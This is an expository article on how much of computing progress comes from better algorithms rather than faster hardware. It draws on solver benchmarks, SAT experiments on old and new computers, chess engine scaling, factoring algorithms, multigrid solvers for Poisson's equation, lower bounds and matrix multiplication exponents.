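| | Linear programming | Mixed-integer programming |
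|---|---|---|
| Problems both could solve in 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speed-up from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Speed-up from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Total speed-up | 180 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm gain per year | 12% | 22% |
| Halving time from algorithms | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |

Hardware contributed more than algorithms for linear programming, the reverse of the 1990s result. Bixby's factor of 3,300 over 16 years means that solving time halved about every 16 months. Progress has since slowed to a quarter of that pace or less, and Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004. Extrapolating from the famous factor of 43,000 in 2003 would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next two decades.

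The split between algorithm and hardware gains is also imprecise, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once and most of the old ones could use only one. Some of the gain credited to algorithms therefore comes from hardware that the old programs could not use.

The averages leave out the largest change. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, even with a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average (again a geometric mean) and finished 123 of the 149 in under ten minutes. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so the 830-fold ratio between a day and 104 seconds is not a measured speed-up.

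Koch and colleagues showed how easily the time assigned to each failure can inflate a result. For the same programs and the same 2017 problems, the average speed-up was 37 when they counted each failure as a finish at a one-hour limit, and 335 when the limit was 24 hours. It was 8,125 when they counted each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit.

Faster hardware does much less than newer solvers to make problems solvable. The old solvers needed between two and 24 hours for only 14 problems in the study, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit. The usual conversion of algorithm progress into "equivalent" hardware is therefore rather misleading for mixed-integer programming, because for many problems no realistic amount of extra hardware would have let the old solvers finish.

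### Old solvers on new machines against new solvers on old ones

Bixby estimates that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. He calculated this figure from his chained averages and did not measure it in an experiment.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the experiment for Boolean satisfiability. They put a modern operating system on a 1999 computer, a 467 MHz Pentium III, and compared it with a server bought in 2019. The source code of one old solver had apparently disappeared when its author retired, and colleagues found others on old disks and in mailboxes. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

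| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both groups solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

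This conclusion leaves out an interaction between software and hardware in the table. The old solvers managed 87 problems on the old computer. New software alone adds 37, new hardware alone adds 37, and the two together add 111, for a total of 198. A third of the gain therefore appears only when modern solvers run on modern hardware. The exact fraction means little, because these are counts of solved problems, not speed-ups, and the total is close to the maximum of 200. MapleSat19 is the clearest case of the interaction. It was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

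The result also depends on which solvers are on each team. All three old solvers already used clause learning, the most important advance in the field. Such a solver guesses values for variables until it reaches a contradiction, then works out which guesses caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Donald Knuth has written solvers with and without this technique in the same plain style. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver solved 4 of the problems and his clause-learning solver solved 98. Fichte and colleagues also tried three other old solvers but left them out of the team. The best of these solved only 19 problems on the new computer, and including all three would have lowered the old solvers' average from 80 to below 50.

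### Why exponential problems keep getting easier

Sherry and Thompson's survey records almost no progress for algorithm families whose running time stays exponential. Solvers for these problems have still improved for decades, because real problems are rarely the worst case.

A mixed-integer solver usually begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement and solving the linear program that remains. If the solution uses 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with at most 3 trucks and one with at least 4, and repeats the process on each. It can discard a part as soon as the linear program shows that no solution there can beat the best whole-number solution so far. In the worst case the number of parts doubles with each round of splitting, and nobody knows how to prevent that in general. Most progress has come from techniques that keep the number of parts small on particular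 kinds of problem.

One of Bixby's examples is a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables, on which the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million parts. The difficulty came from a condition like 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers of any size, positive or negative, and the goal is to make x + y as large as possible. The linear program's answer is x + y = 0.5. Splitting on x makes y a fraction, and splitting on y makes x a fraction again, so the splitting goes on forever as x and y move further from zero. But a solver that first divides the condition by 2 gets x + y ≤ 0.5, and since a sum of whole numbers is whole, x + y can be at most 0. This step takes almost no time and lets the solver finish immediately, but it only helps with models that contain such a condition.

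Solvers now contain many of these tricks. Some simplify the problem before the search, some recognize symmetric parts and search only one of them, and some add constraints that cut off fractional answers. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, the old solvers split one problem into 687,056 parts. The new ones split it into 915 and solved it 13,700 times faster, including the hardware gain. Another problem became only 33 times faster, not much more than the new computer alone would give. The old solvers finished two of the 339 problems without any splitting, and the new ones finished 25.

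This also explains why the trend looks steady. Progress on a single problem tends to come as a jump, when someone finds the trick it needs. These jumps happen at different times for different problems, so the average over hundreds of problems looks smooth, as Hernandez and Brown note. The average can still jump when developers add many ideas at once. The largest speed-up in Bixby's series, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the CPLEX team went through some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. A yearly rate for the 1990s therefore includes gains from ideas discovered in the 1970s.

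The worst case is still exponential. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, mentions that "market split" problems proved especially hard for the standard method, even as problems with thousands of variables became routine. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite a lot of effort. They observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last, which suggests that progress should eventually slow, though they had not yet seen this happen.

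An algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily a better solver. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation performed satisfactorily. Researchers replaced it with the dual simplex method, which works extremely well even though it has no polynomial-time guarantee.

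### Tuning to the test

Solver companies compete on public benchmarks, so their developers work hardest on the benchmark problems. Koch and colleagues say that developers have tuned their solvers considerably to the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which favors the new solvers. The satisfiability experiment probably has the same bias. Its 200 problems come from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Developers have often used that set for tuning, but nobody could have tuned a solver to it in 2003.

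There is also a bias in the other direction. People tend not to write models that current solvers can't handle, so test libraries contain too few of the problems that future solvers will make practical.

Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026) describes how fierce the competition became. In 2018 Gurobi advertised itself as 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than a third solver, Xpress, based on 99 of the 240 problems in the new MIPLIB, although only the full set was meant to serve as a benchmark. Gurobi apologized on the last day of the conference, but the other two companies withdrew from Mittelmann's comparisons, and he removed Gurobi's results too.

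His newer tables compare current rivals with each other, so they don't extend the twenty-year record, but they show how much the choice of solver matters. On the 240 problems, with a two-hour limit, the commercial solver COPT recently solved 219 in an average of 101 seconds, while the open-source solver SCIP solved 136 and averaged 1,003 seconds. At the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues measured, solvers would take almost twelve years to become ten times faster. Hardware built for AI has made little difference so far. On 65 linear programs, COPT averaged 25 seconds on an ordinary processor and 21 seconds on an NVIDIA H100.

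Mittelmann also checks for tuning by shuffling the rows and columns of every problem. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, but a solver that depends on the familiar layout may slow down. At a conference in 2025, Huawei's OptVerse came first on a shuffled MIPLIB, averaging 117 seconds to COPT's 133. When Mittelmann repeated the test with a new shuffle, the four other solvers he reran became between 9% and 24% faster, while OptVerse became 48% slower and fell well behind COPT. Some of that could be due to chance or a change of version, but because OptVerse lost its lead after a reshuffle, the first result is not much evidence that its algorithm is better.

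## What do chess, factoring and physics simulation show?

The solver tests cover a few closely related kinds of program. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at a wider range of fields and concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that progress had been mostly smooth from year to year. The data behind the first conclusion are limited, and the second depends a lot on how each field measures progress.

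Katja Grace wrote the report as a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wanted evidence about an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems keep improving the algorithms they run on. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long, and that large jumps would make it easier for one small group to get ahead. She described the report as a collection of first glances and warned that advanced AI would probably attract far more research effort than any of these fields had.

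| Field | Evidence | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Best times in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions | 5–15% a year |
| Chess and Go | Ratings of the best programs | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go |
| Factoring | Largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulation | A published graph and an anecdote | About half due to hardware |
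| Operations research | Solver speeds and scheduling scores | Integer programming about twice as fast each year |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, translation and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

The 50% to 100% range makes sense only as a comparison of doublings or rating points. If hardware became 1,000 times faster (about ten doublings), algorithms would have added a factor of 32 (five doublings) at the low end of the range and another factor of 1,000 at the high end.

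Few of the six fields allow a comparison between the contributions of hardware and algorithms. Grace credits hardware with about half of the progress in chess, Go and physics simulation, but calls the chess estimates very noisy. She could not tell how much hardware contributed to progress in factoring.

The satisfiability data are erratic, even though they come from a competition with published times. For industrial and handcrafted problems, solving times fell by 13% a year between the first two competitions and by 36% a year between the next two, although a change of processor may explain some of the difference. Over both periods, they fell by 19% a year, which is above the range in the report's summary. Times improved more than twice as fast on the hardest problems as on the easiest. Examples that João Marques-Silva, a solver researcher, had picked to illustrate progress show much faster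 improvement. The time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, about 16,000-fold, on unknown hardware.

Grace knew about this selection problem and advises readers to trust competitions more than examples that somebody chose afterwards. But the choice of fields has the same weakness. In the discussion below MIRI's announcement, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter thought that the fields were largely those whose data was easiest to get. Another pointed to a talk on verifiable computation, in which one computer proves to another that it did a calculation correctly. The speaker claimed an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years. Including one such field among the six would have changed the report's conclusions. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50% to 100% figure, but added "with low confidence"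 and said that its authors had not recently examined the topic themselves.

### What is a rating point worth?

Chess has the longest record, but it is kept in Elo points, which measure how players perform against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% (counting a draw as half a win), 200 points above about 76%, and 400 points above about 91%. To convert a gain in points into a speed-up, we need to find how much more computing power the weaker program would need to match the stronger one.

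A rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling the computing power adds 70 points. At that rate, gaining 50 points a year would equal making programs 64% faster each year. But the gain from doubling varies widely. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) measured it by having Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, play against copies of itself with half the thinking time. The rows below show 16-fold reductions, and a position is one board arrangement that the program examines.

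| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

At the top of this table, it takes about six times the computing power to gain 50 points. At the bottom, 11% more is enough. The same 50 points a year could therefore stand for very different speed-ups in different decades. (The losses may be somewhat too large, because matches between versions of one program exaggerate rating differences.)

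*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds a similar pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where steady improvement in results takes exponential growth in computing power. It attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power. Grace's estimate of about half for chess and Go is near the bottom of that range.

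Grace's sources for chess disagree just as widely. By one older estimate, faster hardware added 200 rating points for each extra move of lookahead, enough to explain all progress from 1978 to 1989 without better software. She finds this implausible because, on equal hardware, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006.

Almost all of that later gain came in a single jump around 2008. The jump is largest on a Swedish rating list, but that list moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the jump equalled four years of normal progress, and that progress was otherwise regular from 1984 to 2018. Hippke suspects the jump is an artifact of the Swedish list, but Grace found jumps at about the same time in two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so at least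 part of it was probably real.

### Old engines on new computers

AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted to know how much of the progress in chess programs, or engines, would have been useful on the computers of the past. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates better software and bigger computers from a third factor, software that suits bigger computers. He proposed two tests, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of them:

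1. Run the old engine on its own old hardware, and find how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on new hardware, and find how much computing power the old engine needs to compete.

The first test measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. The second also includes adaptation to bigger computers, so it should give a larger factor.

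Hippke had already done something close to the first test. Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, on an ordinary PC from 1997. That was the year he lost to the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue. The PC programs of the time did not reach his level until about 2006, on much faster machines.

For the second test, Hippke tried Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the result could not show how much weaker it was. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares two engines closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, while good desktop processors became only about eight times faster in those eight years.

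Hippke concludes that computing power explains 30% to 50% of the gain in rating and algorithms the rest. An eightfold increase in computing power gave the old version of Stockfish 189 points. That is about 50% of the gap between the versions on a list with many engines (379 points) and 30% of the gap when Stockfish plays itself (631 points). The larger gap is hard to reconcile with the factor of 32, because the last two of its five doublings would have to add the other 442 points. Measuring both contributions in doublings of computing power avoids this problem and gives three for hardware and five for algorithms.

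Nobody in this exchange ran both tests on the same pair of engines, but Hippke's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain disappears on old hardware. Rebel 6 is rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reaches 2439 with 17,000 positions per move. Hippke gives 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium, so the 90 MHz machine could examine about 1.3 million in three minutes, a normal allowance for a tournament move. Stockfish 8 therefore needs about one-eightieth of the Pentium's computing power to match Rebel 6. This is a little over six doublings in about 21 years, or 0.3 a year, compared with five doublings in eight years, or 0.6 a year, on modern hardware.

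By this estimate, about half of the yearly gain from algorithms disappears on old hardware. The true share could easily be a third or two-thirds, because the two comparisons cover different engines and periods, the ratings come from different lists, and Hippke played only fast games in the second comparison. He also thinks rewriting Stockfish 8 for old machines might make it run a few times as fast. If it ran four times as fast, the share would fall to a little over a third. In the satisfiability experiment with 1999 and 2019 computers, a third of the total gain similarly appeared only when new solvers ran on new machines.

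One reason is that developers test their engines at the speeds of current computers, and hardly anyone tries to make them play well when they can search only a few thousand positions per move. Another is that Stockfish has used a neural network to judge positions since version 12, so some of version 13's advantage comes from computation done during its development. A commenter on Christiano's post describes a more extreme case in Go. The program KataGo, running on one processor core and simulating just one continuation per move, is stronger than older programs were on large clusters, but training its network on twenty-year-old hardware would have been hopeless. Counting all of these gains as algorithmic progress would overstate what better ideas alone could have achieved in the 1990s.

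### Factoring large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. In Grace's data, the largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. However, the computation used to set a record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990. She couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, but the standard formulas for how much computation the main algorithms need give a rough idea of how much each contributed.

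Trial division, the brute-force method, divides N by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and may have to continue up to the square root of N. Adding two digits to N makes this about ten times as much work.

The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in the early 1980s, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. Take N = 1,649. Dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the squares of 114 and 80 must leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with N, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. The method works because remainders such as 32 and 200 contain only small primes, which makes it easy to find a combination that gives a square. The "sieve" is a fast way of finding such remainders among many candidates. The cost is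 about

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp its inverse.

The number field sieve, from around 1990, also looks for matching squares, but it uses a more elaborate number system in which the candidates are much smaller when N is large. Smaller candidates are more likely to consist only of small primes. The cost is about

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

If N has d digits, the number of digits in the operation count grows in proportion to d for trial division, roughly with the square root of d for the quadratic sieve, and roughly with the cube root of d for the number field sieve.

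| Method | Operations, 100 digits | Operations, 200 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Quadratic sieve | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²³ |
| Number field sieve | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ |

The quadratic sieve is about 4 × 10³⁴ times faster than trial division at 100 digits and 8 × 10⁷⁶ times faster at 200. The number field sieve is about three times slower than the quadratic sieve at 100 digits but 30 times faster at 200. The formulas behind these estimates omit slower-growing terms, so the ratios are imprecise, though more trustworthy than the operation counts.

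They still put limits on the share of the growth due to computing power, which Grace left unknown. At 5.5 digits a year, the factoring record would have been about 112 digits two decades before it reached 222. With the quadratic sieve, 10,000 times as much computation would have raised it to about 162 digits, which is 50 of the 110 extra digits. If we instead work backward from 222 digits with the number field sieve, the same increase in computation accounts for about 80. Computing power was therefore responsible for between about half and three-quarters of the growth, depending on which algorithm one assumes, and better algorithms and programs were responsible for the rest.

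### Poisson's equation on a cube

Grace's evidence on physics simulation comes mainly from a 2004 report by David Keyes and others, which, she notes, seems to have been written to win support for such simulations. In its graph for fusion energy, software contributed about as much to the speed-up as hardware. According to the same report, hardware made simulations of magnetic materials 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms made them another ten million times faster.

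The best-known example from this field, solving Poisson's equation, is easier to check. The equation describes, for instance, the steady temperature inside a block with known heat sources. A computer solves it on a grid with n points along each side of the block. The temperature at each point must equal the average of its six neighbors plus a term for any heat source there. With n = 64, this gives 64³, or 262,144, equations to solve together.

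Banded elimination solves the equations by removing one unknown at a time. If the points are numbered layer by layer, each unknown is linked only to others at most n² places away. Removing one therefore changes a block of about n² by n² numbers, which takes about n⁴ operations. There are n³ unknowns, so the total is about n⁷.

Another method guesses all the temperatures and repeatedly replaces each with the average of its neighbors. This quickly removes small local errors, but an error that extends across the whole block fades slowly, because each sweep passes information only to the next point. Multigrid methods therefore move to a coarser grid after a few sweeps. Long errors span fewer points there, so they fade faster, and each sweep takes less work because the grid has only an eighth as many points. The method repeats this on ever coarser grids, then carries the corrections back to the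 finest one. All the coarser grids together add only a seventh to the work of one sweep. Full multigrid also starts from the coarsest grid to get a good first guess, and it needs about n³ operations. *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* calls a constant amount of work per unknown optimal, apart from a modest constant factor.

Keyes (2007), in *Petaflop/s, seriously*, gives the dates and costs of four methods. The last two columns below set constant factors to 1.

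| Year | Method | Cost | Operations at n = 64 | Speed-up over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² | – |
| 1950 | Over-relaxation (averaging that overshoots) | n⁴ log n | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 44,000 |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n^3.5 log n | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 8 |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 48 |

For n = 64, the total speed-up of n⁴ is 16,777,216, so a calculation that took six months would take about a second. According to Keyes, this speed-up took about 36 years, and hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months would improve by the same factor in that time.

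This exact tie results from the choice of grid. Over the same 36 years, the speed-up would be about a million with 32 points per side and 268 million with 128. Keyes (2012) traces the comparison to a 1992 US government report.

The choice of starting point also makes the total speed-up look larger. *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Rice, 1976) lists plain repeated averaging among the methods available in 1945. That method needs about n⁵ log n operations, so starting from it would reduce the total speed-up to about 25,000. The paper also includes a 1965 method, based on the fast Fourier transform, that needs about n³ log n operations on a simple cube. For this particular problem, the 1965 method already achieved all but a factor of about six of the 17-million-fold speed-up. Multigrid has the advantage of also working on less regular problems.

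Constant factors reduce the figure further. Ruede (2025) insists on stating them in a talk on the cost of solving Poisson's equation. If multigrid took 50 operations per grid point and elimination took only n⁷ operations in total, the speed-up would be about 340,000.

Rice himself estimated a speed-up of about 50,000 times between 1945 and 1975. He required an accuracy of 0.1% and let the grid vary. Better formulas for relating neighboring points achieve that accuracy with 8 points per side instead of 30, so much of his speed-up comes from needing fewer points. For more general equations on blocks with curved sides, he gets a factor of 12 billion, but he calls most of the methods in that history hypothetical and admits that so much progress is hard to prove. All of these figures describe the same three or four decades of research on closely related problems.

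### How large steps make a smooth curve

Textbook algorithms mostly improve in rare, large steps, and the Poisson problem fits this pattern. More than 15 of its 24 doublings came in the first three years, followed by two decades without any in Keyes's table. Grace's smooth curves are consistent with this because they track something else. A textbook comparison measures how much the work shrinks for a problem of fixed size. Chess ratings and factoring records show the best result people achieved each year, on computers that were steadily getting faster. Hardware supplied a large part of the growth in both, and that part was bound to be fairly smooth.

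Records set on increasingly large problems also make it harder to see when a better algorithm takes over. By the formulas above, the two sieves require the same amount of work at about 125 digits, so the record holders of the early 1990s could switch to the number field sieve at around that size without any sudden gain. Its advantage then grew gradually with the size of the number, reaching a factor of 30 by 200 digits. If N had been fixed at 200 digits from the start, the required work would have fallen 30-fold when the new method appeared.

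These scales also make sudden large speed-ups look small. Near the top of Hippke's table, an algorithm that made Stockfish 16 times faster would add fewer than 100 points, about two years of ordinary progress. In factoring, making the number field sieve 100 times faster would raise a 200-digit record to about 245 digits.

Chess programs probably also did improve smoothly. A commenter on Christiano's post says that progress before neural networks came from accumulating narrow tricks, such as faster ways to store a position and better rules for judging one. He adds that Christiano had picked a field with an unusually long and steady history, which would make it a poor guide to fields where one discovery accounts for most of the progress.

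How smooth progress looks also depends on the time scale. In Go, a series of challenge matches measured the head start a program needed to beat strong young players. The head start fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three-year period. Over the whole decade, it fell by an average of a little under one stone a year.

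## Does a slow algorithm's cost indicate a better one's cost?

A method that works but takes impossibly long, such as trying every route through a hundred towns or waiting for evolution to produce intelligence, shows that the result requires no more computation than that method uses. Computer scientists call this an upper bound, and a single algorithm is enough to establish one. A lower bound, as *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) defines it, has to hold for every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A slow algorithm by itself therefore doesn't show how much less computation a better one could use.

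A slow algorithm's running time has been a poor guide to how fast a better one will be. Problems that started with about equally slow algorithms now have algorithms that differ greatly in speed.

### Where lower bounds come from

The simplest lower bounds come from the size of the input or output. A program that looks for the best stretch in a row of n numbers has to read all n of them, and a program that multiplies two N × N matrices has to write out N² results. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) collected the best lower bounds for the 113 textbook families in Sherry and Thompson's survey. For more than half of them, including factoring, she found only a trivial bound of this kind.

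Sorting by comparison has a stronger lower bound. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Three items have six orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so some lists need a third comparison. In general, the worst case requires at least the base-2 logarithm of n! comparisons, which grows like n log n. For 1,000 items, that minimum is 8,530. Mergesort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges them, never needs more than 8,977.

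This bound covers only programs that sort by comparing items. Counting sort takes O(n) time because it tallies how often each whole number occurs instead of comparing items.

A few problems have a proven exponential lower bound. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves n disks from one of three poles to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare pole, and they must all move again afterwards. Each extra disk therefore at least doubles the number of moves, and the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. The obvious method takes exactly that many, so it is already optimal. OpenDSA, an online textbook, notes that the bound changes if the player may move several disks at once.

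For most problems that seem to need exponential time, nobody has such a proof, only bounds that rest on unproved assumptions. The best-known assumption is P ≠ NP, which says that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, cannot be solved in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

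A stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is roughly that no algorithm for Boolean satisfiability can do much better in the worst case than trying all 2ᵛ settings of v variables. If true, it also limits how much some fairly fast algorithms can be improved. Edit distance is the fewest single-letter changes that turn one string into another, so it is 1 for HUMPTY and DUMPTY. An O(n²) algorithm for it has existed since 1968, and in 2015 two teams showed that a substantially faster one would contradict the hypothesis.

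The argument splits the v variables into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible settings, and writes each list of settings as one long string, constructed so that the edit distance between the two strings shows whether some setting from the first list fits with one from the second. An n² algorithm on strings of that length takes about 2ᵛ steps, no better than brute force, while an n^1.9 algorithm would take only 2^(0.95v). Backurs (2018), a member of one of the teams, showed in his thesis that a similar assumption rules out near-linear algorithms for several other polynomial-time problems.

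### How often do the bounds meet?

At least for textbook problems, a slow algorithm's running time indicates a better one's more often than one might expect. Of Liu's 113 families, 64% have optimal algorithms, meaning that the upper and lower bounds match. In another 15%, the gap between the bounds is smaller than a factor of n. Only four families have bounds so far apart that an exponential improvement is still possible.

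The 64% seems to include 22 families where both bounds are "exponential", mostly because the problem is NP-hard. But P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial time, not an improvement from n! to, say, 1.1ⁿ, which is about 14,000 at n = 100. Without those 22 families, the share with matching bounds falls to between 44% and 49%, which may be why Li and colleagues give it as around half.

About 15% of the lower bounds in Liu's data are conditional on one of the two assumptions, and most of these are for NP-hard problems already counted among the 22 families. Every bound from after the 2000s is conditional. She also points out that textbook problems have probably been studied more than most. Someone with a slow algorithm for an obscure problem is unlikely to find a useful lower bound for it.

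### Same start, different finish

In the pairs below, both problems began with methods of similar cost. The last two rows measure size by the number of digits, d.

| Problem | First method | Best exact method known | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal binary search tree | exponential | n log n | n |
| Traveling salesman | n! | 2ⁿn² | not polynomial, if P ≠ NP |
| Maximum subarray | n³ | n | n |
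| Multiplying N × N matrices | N³ | about N^2.25 | N² (N^2.25 claimed) |
| Testing whether a number is prime | 10^(d/2) | about d⁶ | d |
| Factoring a number | 10^(d/2) | faster than exponential, slower than polynomial | d |

Search trees and the traveling salesman problem both started in Sherry and Thompson's slowest class, and both were improved by dynamic programming, which solves each distinct smaller problem once and stores the answer. A search tree keeps its items in sorted order, so once the program chooses the top item, each of the two branches holds a run of consecutive items. Thirty items have only 465 such runs. Trying every possible top item for every run takes about n³ steps, and Sherry and Thompson report a later method that takes n log n.

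Michael Held and Richard Karp applied the technique to the traveling salesman problem in 1962. The best way to finish a trip depends on which stops the salesman has already visited and where he is now, but not on the order in which he visited them. So the program can keep just the shortest route for each set of visited stops and each current position. For n stops, that reduces the number of steps from about n! to about 2ⁿn². At a billion steps a second, 30 stops take 16 minutes, while trying all 30! orders would take about 8 quadrillion years. But 30 stops have over a billion subsets, and each extra stop doubles that number, so 50 stops would take 89 years.

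One problem became easy and the other stayed exponential because n items have about n²/2 runs but 2ⁿ subsets. No one could have predicted this from the cost of the brute-force methods.

Primality testing and factoring both began with trial division, which finds a factor of N if there is one and otherwise proves that N is prime. Another test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If N is an odd prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 1,649, the remainder is 1,225, so 1,649 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 17 and 97. With repeated squaring, this test takes fewer than 700 squarings for a 200-digit number, compared with up to 10¹⁰⁰ trial divisions.

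Some composite numbers pass this simple test, so a proof of primality requires more. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first polynomial-time test that always gives the right answer and rests on no unproved assumption. Factoring has no such shortcut on ordinary computers, and even the number field sieve is slower than polynomial. Yet Liu lists only the trivial lower bound for it. The two problems may really differ in difficulty, or someone may simply not have found the fast factoring method yet. (Quantum computers could factor in polynomial time, so any real difficulty is specific to ordinary machines.)

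### Matrix multiplication in 2026

Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem went from about n³ steps to about n within a few years. Matrix multiplication also starts with a cubic method, because each of the N² results is a sum of N products, but nobody has found a method that takes only about N² steps. The comparison is slightly unfair because matrix multiplication had less room to improve. Any method has to read the 2N² numbers in two N × N matrices, so it could save at most a factor of about N, whereas the maximum subarray problem had a factor of n² to gain.

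Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this recursively to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the exponent below 2.376 by 1990, and then progress almost stopped. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reached 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. If we ignore constant factors, the whole improvement since 1990 reduces the number of operations by about 6% for matrices with a million rows.

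The lower bound on the exponent was still 2, which did not help researchers judge how much improvement was possible. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) says this bound led many to "optimistically conjecture" that 2 is the true exponent. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions on the matter as based on "a sense of how the world should be". Researchers had also proved that a broad version of the technique behind all the recent records could never get the exponent below 2.3078, but that limit did not apply to other kinds of methods.

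In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, this improvement reduces the operation count by a factor of about five, again ignoring constants. Baitian Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the obstacle that the proof removed to a construction Strassen published in 1987. The construction computes many small matrix products together, and it would be useful to merge them into one large product. But they share a set of variables that act as row labels in some products and as column labels in others, so they can't be merged directly. Strassen and his successors sacrificed part of the gain to get around this. The new proof shows how to merge the products with a loss that becomes negligible in the limit. Applying this merging method alone to the 1987 construction lowers its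 exponent from 2.479 to 2.322.

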